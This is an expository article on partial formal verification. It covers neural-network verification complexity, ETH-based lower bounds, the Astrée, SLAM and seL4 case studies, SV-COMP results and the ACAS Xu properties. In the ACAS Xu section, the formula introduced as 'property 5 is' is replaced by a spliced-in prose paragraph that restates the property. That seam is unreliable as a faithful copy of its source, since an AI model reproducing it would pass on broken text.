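# Partial verification: choosing useful properties to check when complete correctness proofs are out of reach

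## What a partial proof establishes and why a complete one is often out of reach

Partial verification means proving selected properties of a system instead of proving the system correct in every respect. It is part of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish facts about programs. A proof can cover every input in a range, even an infinite one, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the system should do, and finding the proof can take very long. Engineers cannot do this for the whole behaviour of most systems, so they prove a few claims that matter.

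Suppose a program reads the water temperature in a boiler, from 0 to 120 °C, and sets how far a fuel valve opens, from 0 to 100 percent. A *specification* states precisely what a system must do. A complete specification fixes the acceptable output for every input, which here would be a table of permitted valve openings for every temperature. A *property* is one checkable claim about the system, such as that the valve opens at most 10 percent whenever the temperature is between 90 and 120 °C. The *input region* is the set of inputs that the claim covers, here the temperatures from 90 to 120 °C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) writes such a property as x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out, which means that if the input x lies in the region D_in, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set D_out.

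A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute a property and returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". For the boiler, it might return "refuted" with a counterexample, an input that violates the property, such as 93.2 °C, at which the valve opens 14 percent. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is *complete* if, with enough time, it proves or refutes every property it is given. If the sensor reports only whole degrees, a verifier that tries all 31 readings from 90 to 120 is both sound and complete. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete specification".

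Most verifiers compute an *over-approximation* of what a system can do, which is a set that contains every behaviour the system can show and possibly others. If the valve opening in the region ranges from 2 to 7 percent, the interval from 0 to 9 percent is an over-approximation. An *under-approximation* contains only behaviours the system can show, but possibly not all of them. The openings that an engineer recorded in a thousand test runs are an example.

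Partial verification differs from *partial correctness*, an older term from program logic. A program is partially correct if its output meets the specification whenever it terminates, and totally correct if it also always terminates. The specification itself may be complete. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct with respect to any specification.

### Three obstacles

Complete correctness proofs exist for some software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, but they are rare. For many systems, nobody can write the specification that a complete proof would need. For example, a complete specification of a classifier that identifies cats in images would have to give the right answer for every possible grid of pixels, including drawings, half-hidden cats and blurs on which people disagree. Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples because they have no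 such specification. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it is accurate enough, but as Manino and colleagues note, this gives no formal guarantee about how the finished network behaves.

A narrower property can avoid the problem. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, work with local robustness. Given one image with a known label, the network must assign the same label to every image whose pixel values all lie within a distance ε of the original. In one of their settings ε is 2/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 2. People can accept this property without a definition of cats, as long as they agree on the label of one picture and on the premise that a change too small to notice doesn't turn a cat into something else.

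Even when a specification exists, whether a program meets it is undecidable in general, so no verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs. This follows from the halting problem. For any program M, we can build a second program that runs M and then, if M stops, prints an error. The second program never prints an error if and only if M runs forever. A verifier that could always check this property would therefore determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. His theorem rules out a single method for all programs, though many particular programs can still be proved correct. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, far too many to enumerate.

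For an ordinary feedforward neural network, the obstacle to a complete proof is the amount of computation it requires. The halting problem does not arise, because the network has no loops and performs a fixed number of operations on each input before stopping.

### How hard it is to verify a network

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), so for a given input every neuron is either on (z > 0) or off. The network is a linear function plus a constant across all inputs that share an on/off pattern, and finding its largest value over those inputs is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. A verifier can therefore settle any property with linear conditions by checking the patterns one at a time, but a network with n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns.

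Could a cleverer method avoid the enumeration? In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that the problem is NP-complete. The exact question is whether some input in the region leads to an output in a given set, say the set of unsafe outputs. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates into it, so that a fast method for this one would be a fast method for all of them. ("Fast" means that the running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

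The proof needed repair because the obvious certificate, an unsafe input, consists of real numbers, and without a limit on how many digits they need, it might not be short. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange revisited the argument in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), directly proves the missing bound. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

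Later work has shown that verification is hard even in most of the cases that researchers hoped would be easy. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output number, whatever the threshold on the output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is still NP-complete for deep, very thin networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) establishes hardness for networks with random noise on their weights, so the hard cases do not depend on exact weights.

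A refutation is short because it needs only one bad input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A proof that no bad input exists has to account for the whole region, and nobody knows a way to keep such proofs short in general. Complexity theorists describe this difficulty by calling the problem of deciding whether a property holds for every input coNP-complete.

NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network with fixed weights may still be easy to verify. Manino and colleagues say that verifiers already handle robustness properties of some networks with more than a million neurons, although Kaulen and colleagues add that hard properties often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. If P ≠ NP, as nearly everyone believes, no verifier is sound, complete and fast on every network. A verifier can be sound and fast if it is allowed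 to return "unknown", and most practical tools contain one of this kind.

The time needed for verification also depends on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier can enumerate the regions of input space where a network is linear in about n^((ℓ−1)d) time, where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, ℓ the number of layers counting the output, and d the number of inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can enumerate easily, but with ten inputs the maximum rises to about 19 trillion.

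### What changed in October 2026

If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out only polynomial running times, as *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) observes. To rule out some slower algorithms as well, researchers have usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", can all hold at once. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

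The exponential time hypothesis is false, and so is its strong version (SETH). On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic then released its own algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

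None of this makes verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method used in today's practical 3-SAT solvers. The algorithm also gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

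However, some published lower bounds for networks are no longer supported. The clearest case is the claim by Froese and colleagues that the enumeration described above is essentially optimal. ETH implied that no algorithm can find k mutually connected nodes (a clique) in a graph of n nodes in time f(k)·n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. Froese and colleagues turned the clique problem into a verification problem. They take a graph whose nodes have k colours and build a network with k inputs. The network's largest output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph contains a clique with one node of each colour, and at least 1 lower if it does not. With five colours, the largest output is 15 if there is such a clique and at most 14 if there isn't, so proving "the output never exceeds 14" amounts to proving that there is no such clique. The construction is still correct, but the conclusion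 that verification takes time n^(Ω(d)), with an exponent at least proportional to the number of inputs d, depended on ETH. So did their matching bounds for the number of layers, for Lipschitz constants (how sharply an output can change with the input) and for a related problem in geometry. The results of *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) also rely on ETH and SETH.

A lower bound that has lost its supporting assumption may still be true, and researchers have proposed other assumptions to support it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a proposal by Szeider to assume directly that a certain clique problem on a k × k grid is hard. That assumption restores the n^(o(k)) bound for cliques and, through the same construction, the bound for networks. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a weaker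 hypothesis from 1990, under which no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^c) for a fixed c < 1, such as 2^(L^0.99). The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. They show that many ETH-based bounds still hold under it in a slightly weaker form. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness by translating 3-SAT into networks, so some bound of this kind should hold for verification too. Its strength would depend on how much larger the network is than the formula.

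NP-completeness does not depend on ETH, so it still holds. The same is true of a finer result by Froese and colleagues, W[1]-hardness in the number of inputs, d. If FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption Molter uses as a basis for new lower bounds, this result rules out running times of the form f(d)·N^c, where N is the size of the problem and c does not depend on d. P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect AI to settle it soon.

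### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier usually checks a property numerically. Let M be the largest valve opening between 90 and 120 °C. The property is that M is at most 10. The verifier may be unable to compute M, but it can find a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The opening at any temperature it tries in this range gives a lower bound, and an over-approximation gives an upper bound.

| Best value found (L) | Upper bound (U) | Verdict on "at most 10" |
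|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | proved |
| 12 | 30 | refuted |
| 8 | 14 | unknown |

In the first row, the property holds wherever M falls between 6 and 9. In the second, one temperature with an opening of 12 percent has already broken the property, so the poor upper bound doesn't matter. The third row leaves the question open. The 14 may come from behaviour that the over-approximation includes but the real controller never shows, or an untried temperature may break the property. An incomplete verifier may stop there, while a complete one continues, typically by cutting the region into smaller pieces and bounding each separately.

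For a property that sets a minimum, such as local robustness, the bounds swap roles. The quantity in local robustness is the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The network keeps its answer as long as the smallest margin in the region is above zero. *Fast and Complete* (2020) puts properties in the general form f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region. A nonnegative sound lower bound on f proves the property, and finding one often takes much less computation than finding the exact minimum.

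A proof guarantees a property only for the inputs in its region. The boiler may still flood with fuel at 89 °C, which is outside the region. Even inside it, the valve may open 10 percent when it should be shut, because the property allows that. Similarly, the definition of robustness that Manino and colleagues use requires the network to give nearby images the same answer as the original image, but doesn't require that answer to be right, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" satisfies it. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare against the true label and report ordinary accuracy alongside certified accuracy. The proof is also usually about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the program people run rounds after nearly every step.

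## Narrow properties in conventional software

Engineers have verified narrow properties of large commercial programs since the early 2000s. Few of those programs had a complete formal specification, so the engineers looked for properties that everyone could accept without one.

### Run-time errors in Airbus flight software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building Astrée, a verifier for C programs, in 2001. It tries to prove that a program will never have a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large for its format. An error of the last kind, called an arithmetic overflow, led to the destruction of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

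Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, chose to check for run-time errors because every specification of critical software forbids them and a tool can read the conditions off the source code. For example, wherever the program computes 1/x, x must not be zero. Engineers don't have to write down what the aircraft should do. They only add facts about the program's environment, mainly the ranges of some hardware inputs and a maximum running time.

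Astrée uses *abstract interpretation*, which runs the program on sets of values instead of single values. This over-approximates the values each variable can hold at each point in the program. The tool is sound, but it can raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that never occur.

The main program in the 2003 study had 132,000 lines of C. Blanchet and colleagues started with an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on it, and their improvements cut the number to 11, or 3 on some versions of the program. In November 2003, Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors in 1 hour 20 minutes, with no false alarms, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Analysing the control code of the larger A380 took 14 hours and also produced no false alarms.

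In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, describe how they reached zero alarms on another program, of about 200,000 lines. The first run gave 467 alarms. A new option from the analyser's developers made the analysis of loops more precise and left 327. Many of these came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between one entry and the next. Suppose the table holds 10, 20 and 30, and the program may start from the first or the second entry. The analyser recorded only that the current entry was between 10 and 20 and the next between 20 and 30, so the difference seemed to range from 0 to 20, making division by zero seem possible. Once the engineers set the analyser to treat each position separately, the difference was 10 every time. That change left 11 alarms.

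One of the 11 was real. The program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum, but it read the inputs again for the division, and by then they could have dropped to zero. A test would catch this only if the inputs changed between the two reads.

### Rules for Windows device drivers

A device driver is a program that lets an operating system control a piece of hardware. Hardware makers write many of the drivers for Windows, and each driver has to follow rules when it calls functions in the Windows kernel, the core of the system. For example, a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, so it breaks the rule if it acquires the same lock twice in a row.

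Microsoft built a verifier called SLAM to check such rules, and packaged it with a set of rules as the Static Driver Verifier (SDV). *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives two reasons for choosing drivers. Thousands of drivers use the same functions, so each rule can be used to check many drivers. Most rules concern the order of calls, so a verifier can ignore nearly all the data a driver handles.

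SLAM first replaces the driver with a simplified program whose variables are all true or false. At first, the only variable might be "the lock is held". Consider a driver that acquires a lock if x > 0, does some work, and then releases the lock if x > 0. The simplified program doesn't track x, so it can release the lock without having acquired it, which breaks the rule. SLAM then checks whether the real driver can follow this path. It can't, because x would have to be both positive and not positive. SLAM adds the variable "x > 0" to the simplified program and tries again, and the proof succeeds. This loop is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. It can go on forever, so SDV stops any run after 20 minutes.

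In one trial, SDV checked 80 rules on 100 drivers totaling 450,000 lines of code. The 8,000 runs took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and over 97 percent ended with a proof or a bug report. During the development of Windows 7, SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, although Microsoft had already run all its other tools on them. Between 90 and 98 percent of its reports were real bugs, depending on the type of driver.

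These proofs depend on hand-written stand-ins for the Windows functions a driver calls. Ideally, each stand-in allows everything the real function can do, but if it leaves out some behaviour, SDV can miss a bug. SLAM also handles only sequential programs and works poorly with complex data structures in memory.

Microsoft has since retired SDV and replaced it with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code with database-style queries. According to the *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, Microsoft chose CodeQL because it works on more kinds of driver projects, lets developers write their own queries, and has a dedicated team at GitHub maintaining it. Microsoft acknowledges that CodeQL does not yet offer the same checks as SDV.

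### Agreement with a small model at Amazon

ShardStore stores customers' data on disks for Amazon's S3 cloud service. The program has over 40,000 lines of Rust code, and its engineers change it constantly. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021), Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues considered a full proof impractical at this scale. They still wanted to check a deeper property than the absence of run-time errors, namely that the system never loses or alters data unless it is supposed to.

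ShardStore's specification is a much simpler program called a reference model. ShardStore keeps a complicated index on disk, while the model uses an ordinary in-memory table. The models total 1 percent of the size of the real code. The property to check is that the model and the real system hold the same data after every operation.

The team tests this property rather than proving it. A test program generates random sequences of operations, runs each on both versions and compares the results. It runs tens of millions of sequences before every release. To cover crashes, the team extended the model to specify which recent data a crash may destroy. For operations that overlap in time, they use a different tool that explores many possible orderings. They have no automated check for crashes during overlapping operations.

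The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. One, which few engineers would think to test for, involved blocks of data that carry a random identifier at both ends. A crash wiped out the last bytes of one block, and the next block started at that spot with a fixed marker. If the marker happened to match the lost bytes, the damaged block looked intact, and a clean-up routine then skipped the good block after it and lost that block's data.

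Bornholt and colleagues acknowledge that random testing can miss bugs. Amazon's checks cover only a sample of runs, but they test a much stronger property than the weak one Astrée proves for every run.

### The full proof of seL4

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. The specification describes the effect of every system call, so the proof covers far more than crashes and run-time errors. It has about 200,000 lines, which people wrote and a program called Isabelle checked.

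The correctness proof for the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. About 9 of the 20 went into tools and methods that other projects can reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. At the original rate per line of code, a full proof of the 132,000-line Airbus program would take about 300 person-years.

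Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof found another 144. Many were simple mistakes, but some could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Even this proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management are correct, and it leaves out 1,200 lines of startup code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

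Changes also take a lot of effort. The team needed less than a week to repair the proof after adding one simple system call, but a set of larger features, including interrupts, took 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof work. A team that changes its code every day, like Amazon's, could hardly keep such a proof up to date.

### False alarms or missed bugs

No tool can be perfect on all programs, so designers must choose which mistakes to allow. A sound verifier such as Astrée misses no violation of its property but raises false alarms. A tool that reports only violations it has triggered, such as a test suite, raises no false alarms as long as the specification is right, but it misses bugs.

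Checking false alarms in large programs takes a lot of time. The École Normale Supérieure puts the typical false alarm rate for general-purpose analysers at 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations. Even at 1 percent, a program with 100,000 operations produces 1,000 false alarms. At two hours each, an engineer would need 2,000 hours to check them, or about a year of work. Suppose this analyser is sound, and a second, unsound tool raises no false alarms but misses four bugs that the first one finds. The sound tool is worth the extra time if an average missed bug would take more than 500 hours to put right.

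In flight control, one missed bug can destroy an aircraft, so the sound tool is clearly the better choice. The programs also share a common structure and use only part of the C language, so the developers can tune the analyser to one family of programs until the false alarms nearly disappear. Amazon's S3 is much less suited to a sound tool. It keeps copies of all data on several machines, so a crash bug on one machine creates repair work but doesn't lose a customer's files. The code also changes too often for anyone to keep retuning an analyser.

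A sound tool gives its guarantee only after somebody has dealt with every alarm. Delmas and Souyris explain that one alarm can hide others. If a program may write past the end of an array, Astrée reports this and then analyses only the runs in which the write was valid. The invalid write might have set another variable to zero and caused a division by zero later, which Astrée would not report. By contrast, each failing test is useful even if nobody looks at the rest.

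### What verifiers check routinely

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares verifiers on a public collection of programs. The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks in C, as Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report. Each task asks whether one program has one of six properties:

| Property | What a proof guarantees |
|---|---|
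| Reachability | The program never calls a given function, usually one that marks an error |
| Memory safety | Every use and release of memory is valid, and the program never loses track of memory it has reserved |
| Memory cleanup | The program releases all its memory before it ends |
| No overflow | Calculations with signed integers never exceed their range |
| No data race | Parallel parts of the program never access the same data in conflicting ways without coordination |
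| Termination | The program always stops |

Five of the six apply to almost any C program. The exception is reachability, which lets engineers state a rule of their own. They add code that calls an error function if the rule is broken, then have the verifier try to prove that the call never happens. SLAM turns its lock rule into the same kind of check.

Verifiers' success varies a lot with the type of program. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, the verifier CPAchecker got the maximum score on 3,271 memory-safety tasks from one test collection. In the Hardware reachability category, no tool scored more than 450 out of 1,951 points.

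The scoring also penalizes mistakes. A correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly reported violation earns 1, while a false alarm loses 16 points and a wrong proof loses 32, as many as 16 correct proofs earn. Infer, a bug finder that took part without support from its developers, scored −104,028 on a set of 6,789 programs that all satisfy their property, which means it raised at least 6,502 false alarms. In 2026, UAutomizer won the separate ranking for proofs and Symbiotic won the one for violations.

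### Proofs written by AI

Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months on the abstract specification of seL4 and 20 person-years on the proof. AI that writes proofs could therefore save most of the labor in a project like this, and the proof checker would reject any wrong proof.

Measurements from 2025 show fast progress on short programs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 189 tasks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0 percent, but a valid proof for only 3.6 percent.

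Later that year, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), in which models write both the code and the proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 82 percent in Dafny (a language that leaves most proof steps to an automatic solver). On an older test, where models only add the missing hints to existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

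By late 2025, proof was no longer much of an obstacle for short Dafny programs with a given specification. A kernel is harder to verify because its parts depend on each other. The seL4 proof needed more than 150 invariants, facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. These took up 80 percent of the work in the first and larger of the proof's two stages.

As proofs take less effort, specifications make up more of the remaining work, and older projects suggest that this work is easy to underestimate. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one. Around half of these changes fixed bugs in the design or its algorithms, so the four person-months of specification work had produced only a first draft. A senior manager at Microsoft once complained that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules", the rules that SDV checks.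 The SDV team then wrote guidelines, and engineers and interns with no background in verification wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version.

Attempting a proof exposes contradictions within a specification or between the specification and the code, but not requirements that everyone forgot. The seL4 project warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not cover.

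## Choosing a property and writing it down

Before running a verifier, engineers need a systematic way to collect candidate properties, and criteria for rejecting the ones that aren't worth proving.

### Where candidates come from

In *hazard analysis*, engineers list the accidents a system could cause and work back to the outputs that would lead to each one. For example, a boiler can explode if the burner runs hard while the water is already hot, which gives the property that when the water is above 90 °C, the valve opens at most 10 percent. According to the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, developers need evidence that a learned model meets its safety requirements in every operating scenario they have defined. Each of those scenarios is a natural choice of input region.

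Physics and law also set limits. A power plant can't produce more than its maximum output, so no plan for the grid should require it to. EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, includes a benchmark based on this rule. The benchmark requires a small network that recognises the question to recognise reworded versions of it too.

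Some properties follow from what the task means. For example, databases can use a neural network to estimate how many rows a query will match. Nobody knows the right number without running the query, but a search for customers aged 20 to 40 cannot match fewer rows than a search for customers aged 25 to 35. This holds for any table, so engineers can require the network's estimates to satisfy it without looking at the data.

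If an older, trusted system does the same job, engineers can require the new one to agree with it, as Amazon does with its reference models. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two networks, each taking five inputs between 0 and 1, whose first outputs must never differ by more than 0.125. This kind of check suits a network that engineers have compressed or retrained, but any mistake in the old system becomes part of the specification.

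The rule about customers' ages compares two runs of the same network, which makes it a *relational property*. It is a case of monotonicity, which requires that the output never falls when a certain input rises. Fairness can take a similar form, for example that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study *global robustness*, which requires that

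‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every pair of inputs x and x′ in the whole input space. The left side means that no single input value differs by more than ε. In a car's cruise control, the property means that similar traffic always leads to similar acceleration.

Stating a relational property doesn't require knowing the right output for any input, but the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. This doubles the number of neurons from n to 2n and raises the maximum number of on/off patterns from 2^n to 2^(2n). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) could prove global robustness only for small networks.

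Global robustness also needs a different definition for classifiers. If any two images within ε of each other had to get the same label, only a classifier that gives every image the same label could satisfy the property. This is because a series of steps smaller than ε can turn any image into any other, such as a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the label could not change at any step. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that avoids this problem by letting the classifier decline to answer in a band between the classes.

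### Five tests for a candidate

One way to judge the harm a violation would do is to imagine the verifier returning a counterexample and ask what the team would change. If they would change nothing, the property isn't worth the computing time.

Engineers can estimate how much of real use the input region covers by counting the share of logged inputs that fall inside it. A low share is a serious weakness for a claim about everyday reliability, but it is acceptable if the region contains the dangerous inputs. The boiler, for example, may spend only a few minutes a year above 90 °C, but that is when it is dangerous.

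Some properties depend on a concept that nobody has formalised. To prove that "the car brakes for every pedestrian", engineers would need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They can sometimes avoid this by stating the property in terms of a number the system already computes. For example, they might require the car to brake whenever its detector reports a pedestrian within 20 metres. A proof of this property covers the braking logic but not the detector.

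A property is harder for a verifier to prove or disprove when it involves a large region, many inputs, nonlinear conditions or a second copy of the network. A trial on a small part of the region gives a first indication of whether the full check is feasible.

**Would a useless system satisfy the property?** A boiler valve that never opens satisfies "the valve is at most 10 percent open above 90 °C". Engineers can find such gaps by breaking the system on purpose, for example by holding its output constant or swapping two outputs, and then running the verifier again. If the verifier still proves the property, the property doesn't rule out that fault. Software testers evaluate test suites the same way, through mutation testing. A property that fails this test may still be worth proving, but it needs a second property alongside it. If the valve must also be at least 40 percent open below 50 °C,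 a valve stuck in one position can't satisfy both.

### The ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its properties are the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these need less than 3 megabytes.

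Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), ρ; the angle at which the intruder appears, θ; the intruder's heading relative to one's own, ψ; and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because the system picks one according to the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated (nine options).

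Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues went further and tried to prove ten properties:

| No. | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | COC scores at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as 1 | COC does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
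| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Advice is not COC | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Advice is not COC | 42 | All proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | COC | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | COC or weak left | 1 | Refuted |
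| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | COC | 1 | Proved |

In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, property 3 is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ COC does not have the lowest score,

and property 5 is

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" checks that a collision-avoidance network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. To write this property down, it gives "near" and "approaching from the left" numerical bounds: 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400. Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the angle to the intruder and ψ is the intruder's heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own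 heading, and v_own and v_int are the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so the property requires "strong right" to have the lowest score for every input within these bounds.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) credits most of these properties, nine in total, to the engineers who designed the system.

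The two refuted properties show why the question about harm should come first. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the failures were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was a turn, COC can score poorly even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed on one network. The counterexample was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

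The properties can miss serious faults. Suppose we replace a network with one that ignores its inputs and always scores strong left 0, COC 1 and everything else 2. The aircraft then always turns hard left. Yet COC scores below 1500 and is never the worst or best option, so properties 1 to 4 all hold. Property 9 also holds, because it requires strong left. Only properties 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 fail, and they apply to only four networks. We could replace the other 41 networks with this constant one without violating any of the ten properties.

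The VNN-COMP version of the benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 tasks. The constant network would satisfy the property in 181 of them, so a high number of proved tasks is weak evidence that the networks give good advice. The benchmark can still be used to compare verifiers, because proving these properties of the real networks takes work.

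The regions are also small. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs, which property 7 covers entirely. That fraction is by volume and doesn't measure how often the region comes up in real use. The region is also odd because the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Property 3 rules out a COC at that moment but doesn't require a warning while there is still time to turn.

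None of the ten properties concerns a sequence of advice, so a system that alternates between advising left and right could satisfy them all. They also don't cover noisy sensors or encounters with two intruders. Nor do they require that the aircraft stay apart, which depends on much more than the networks.

### Database indexes, aircraft parts and power grids

Three other benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues show how much the choice of property depends on what people know about the right answer.

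A learned index is a network that predicts a record's position in a database from its key. If the prediction error never exceeds a known limit, the database only has to search a short stretch around the predicted position. The property to verify consists of many pairs of intervals. For any key in the first interval of a pair, the network must predict a position in the second. Engineers can compute the right position for every stored key, so they have something close to a complete specification, which a network with a constant output would fail.

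Nobody knows the correct remaining life of an aircraft part in advance. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate it from recent sensor readings, along with three types of property to check. The robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 of the inputs to change by 5 to 40 percent. The monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 percent. Both apply only around sample points from the test data. The third type is an if-then rule that requires the estimate to fall within an expected range when the readings are in certain ranges. A network that always predicts the same lifetime would pass the robustness checks, and also the monotonicity checks if they allow equal outputs. The if-then rules are meant to tie the estimate to the actual state of the part.

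Neural networks for power grids predict how much each plant should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. Checking that a prediction is physically possible is much easier than finding the best one. Four useful properties to check are that the power entering and leaving each node balances, no line carries more than its limit, generators stay within their ranges, and voltages stay within theirs, all up to a tolerance. A network that always gave the same output would fail these checks because demand changes. A prediction with all four properties would pass even at twice the necessary cost, so the network also needs an ordinary test of cost.

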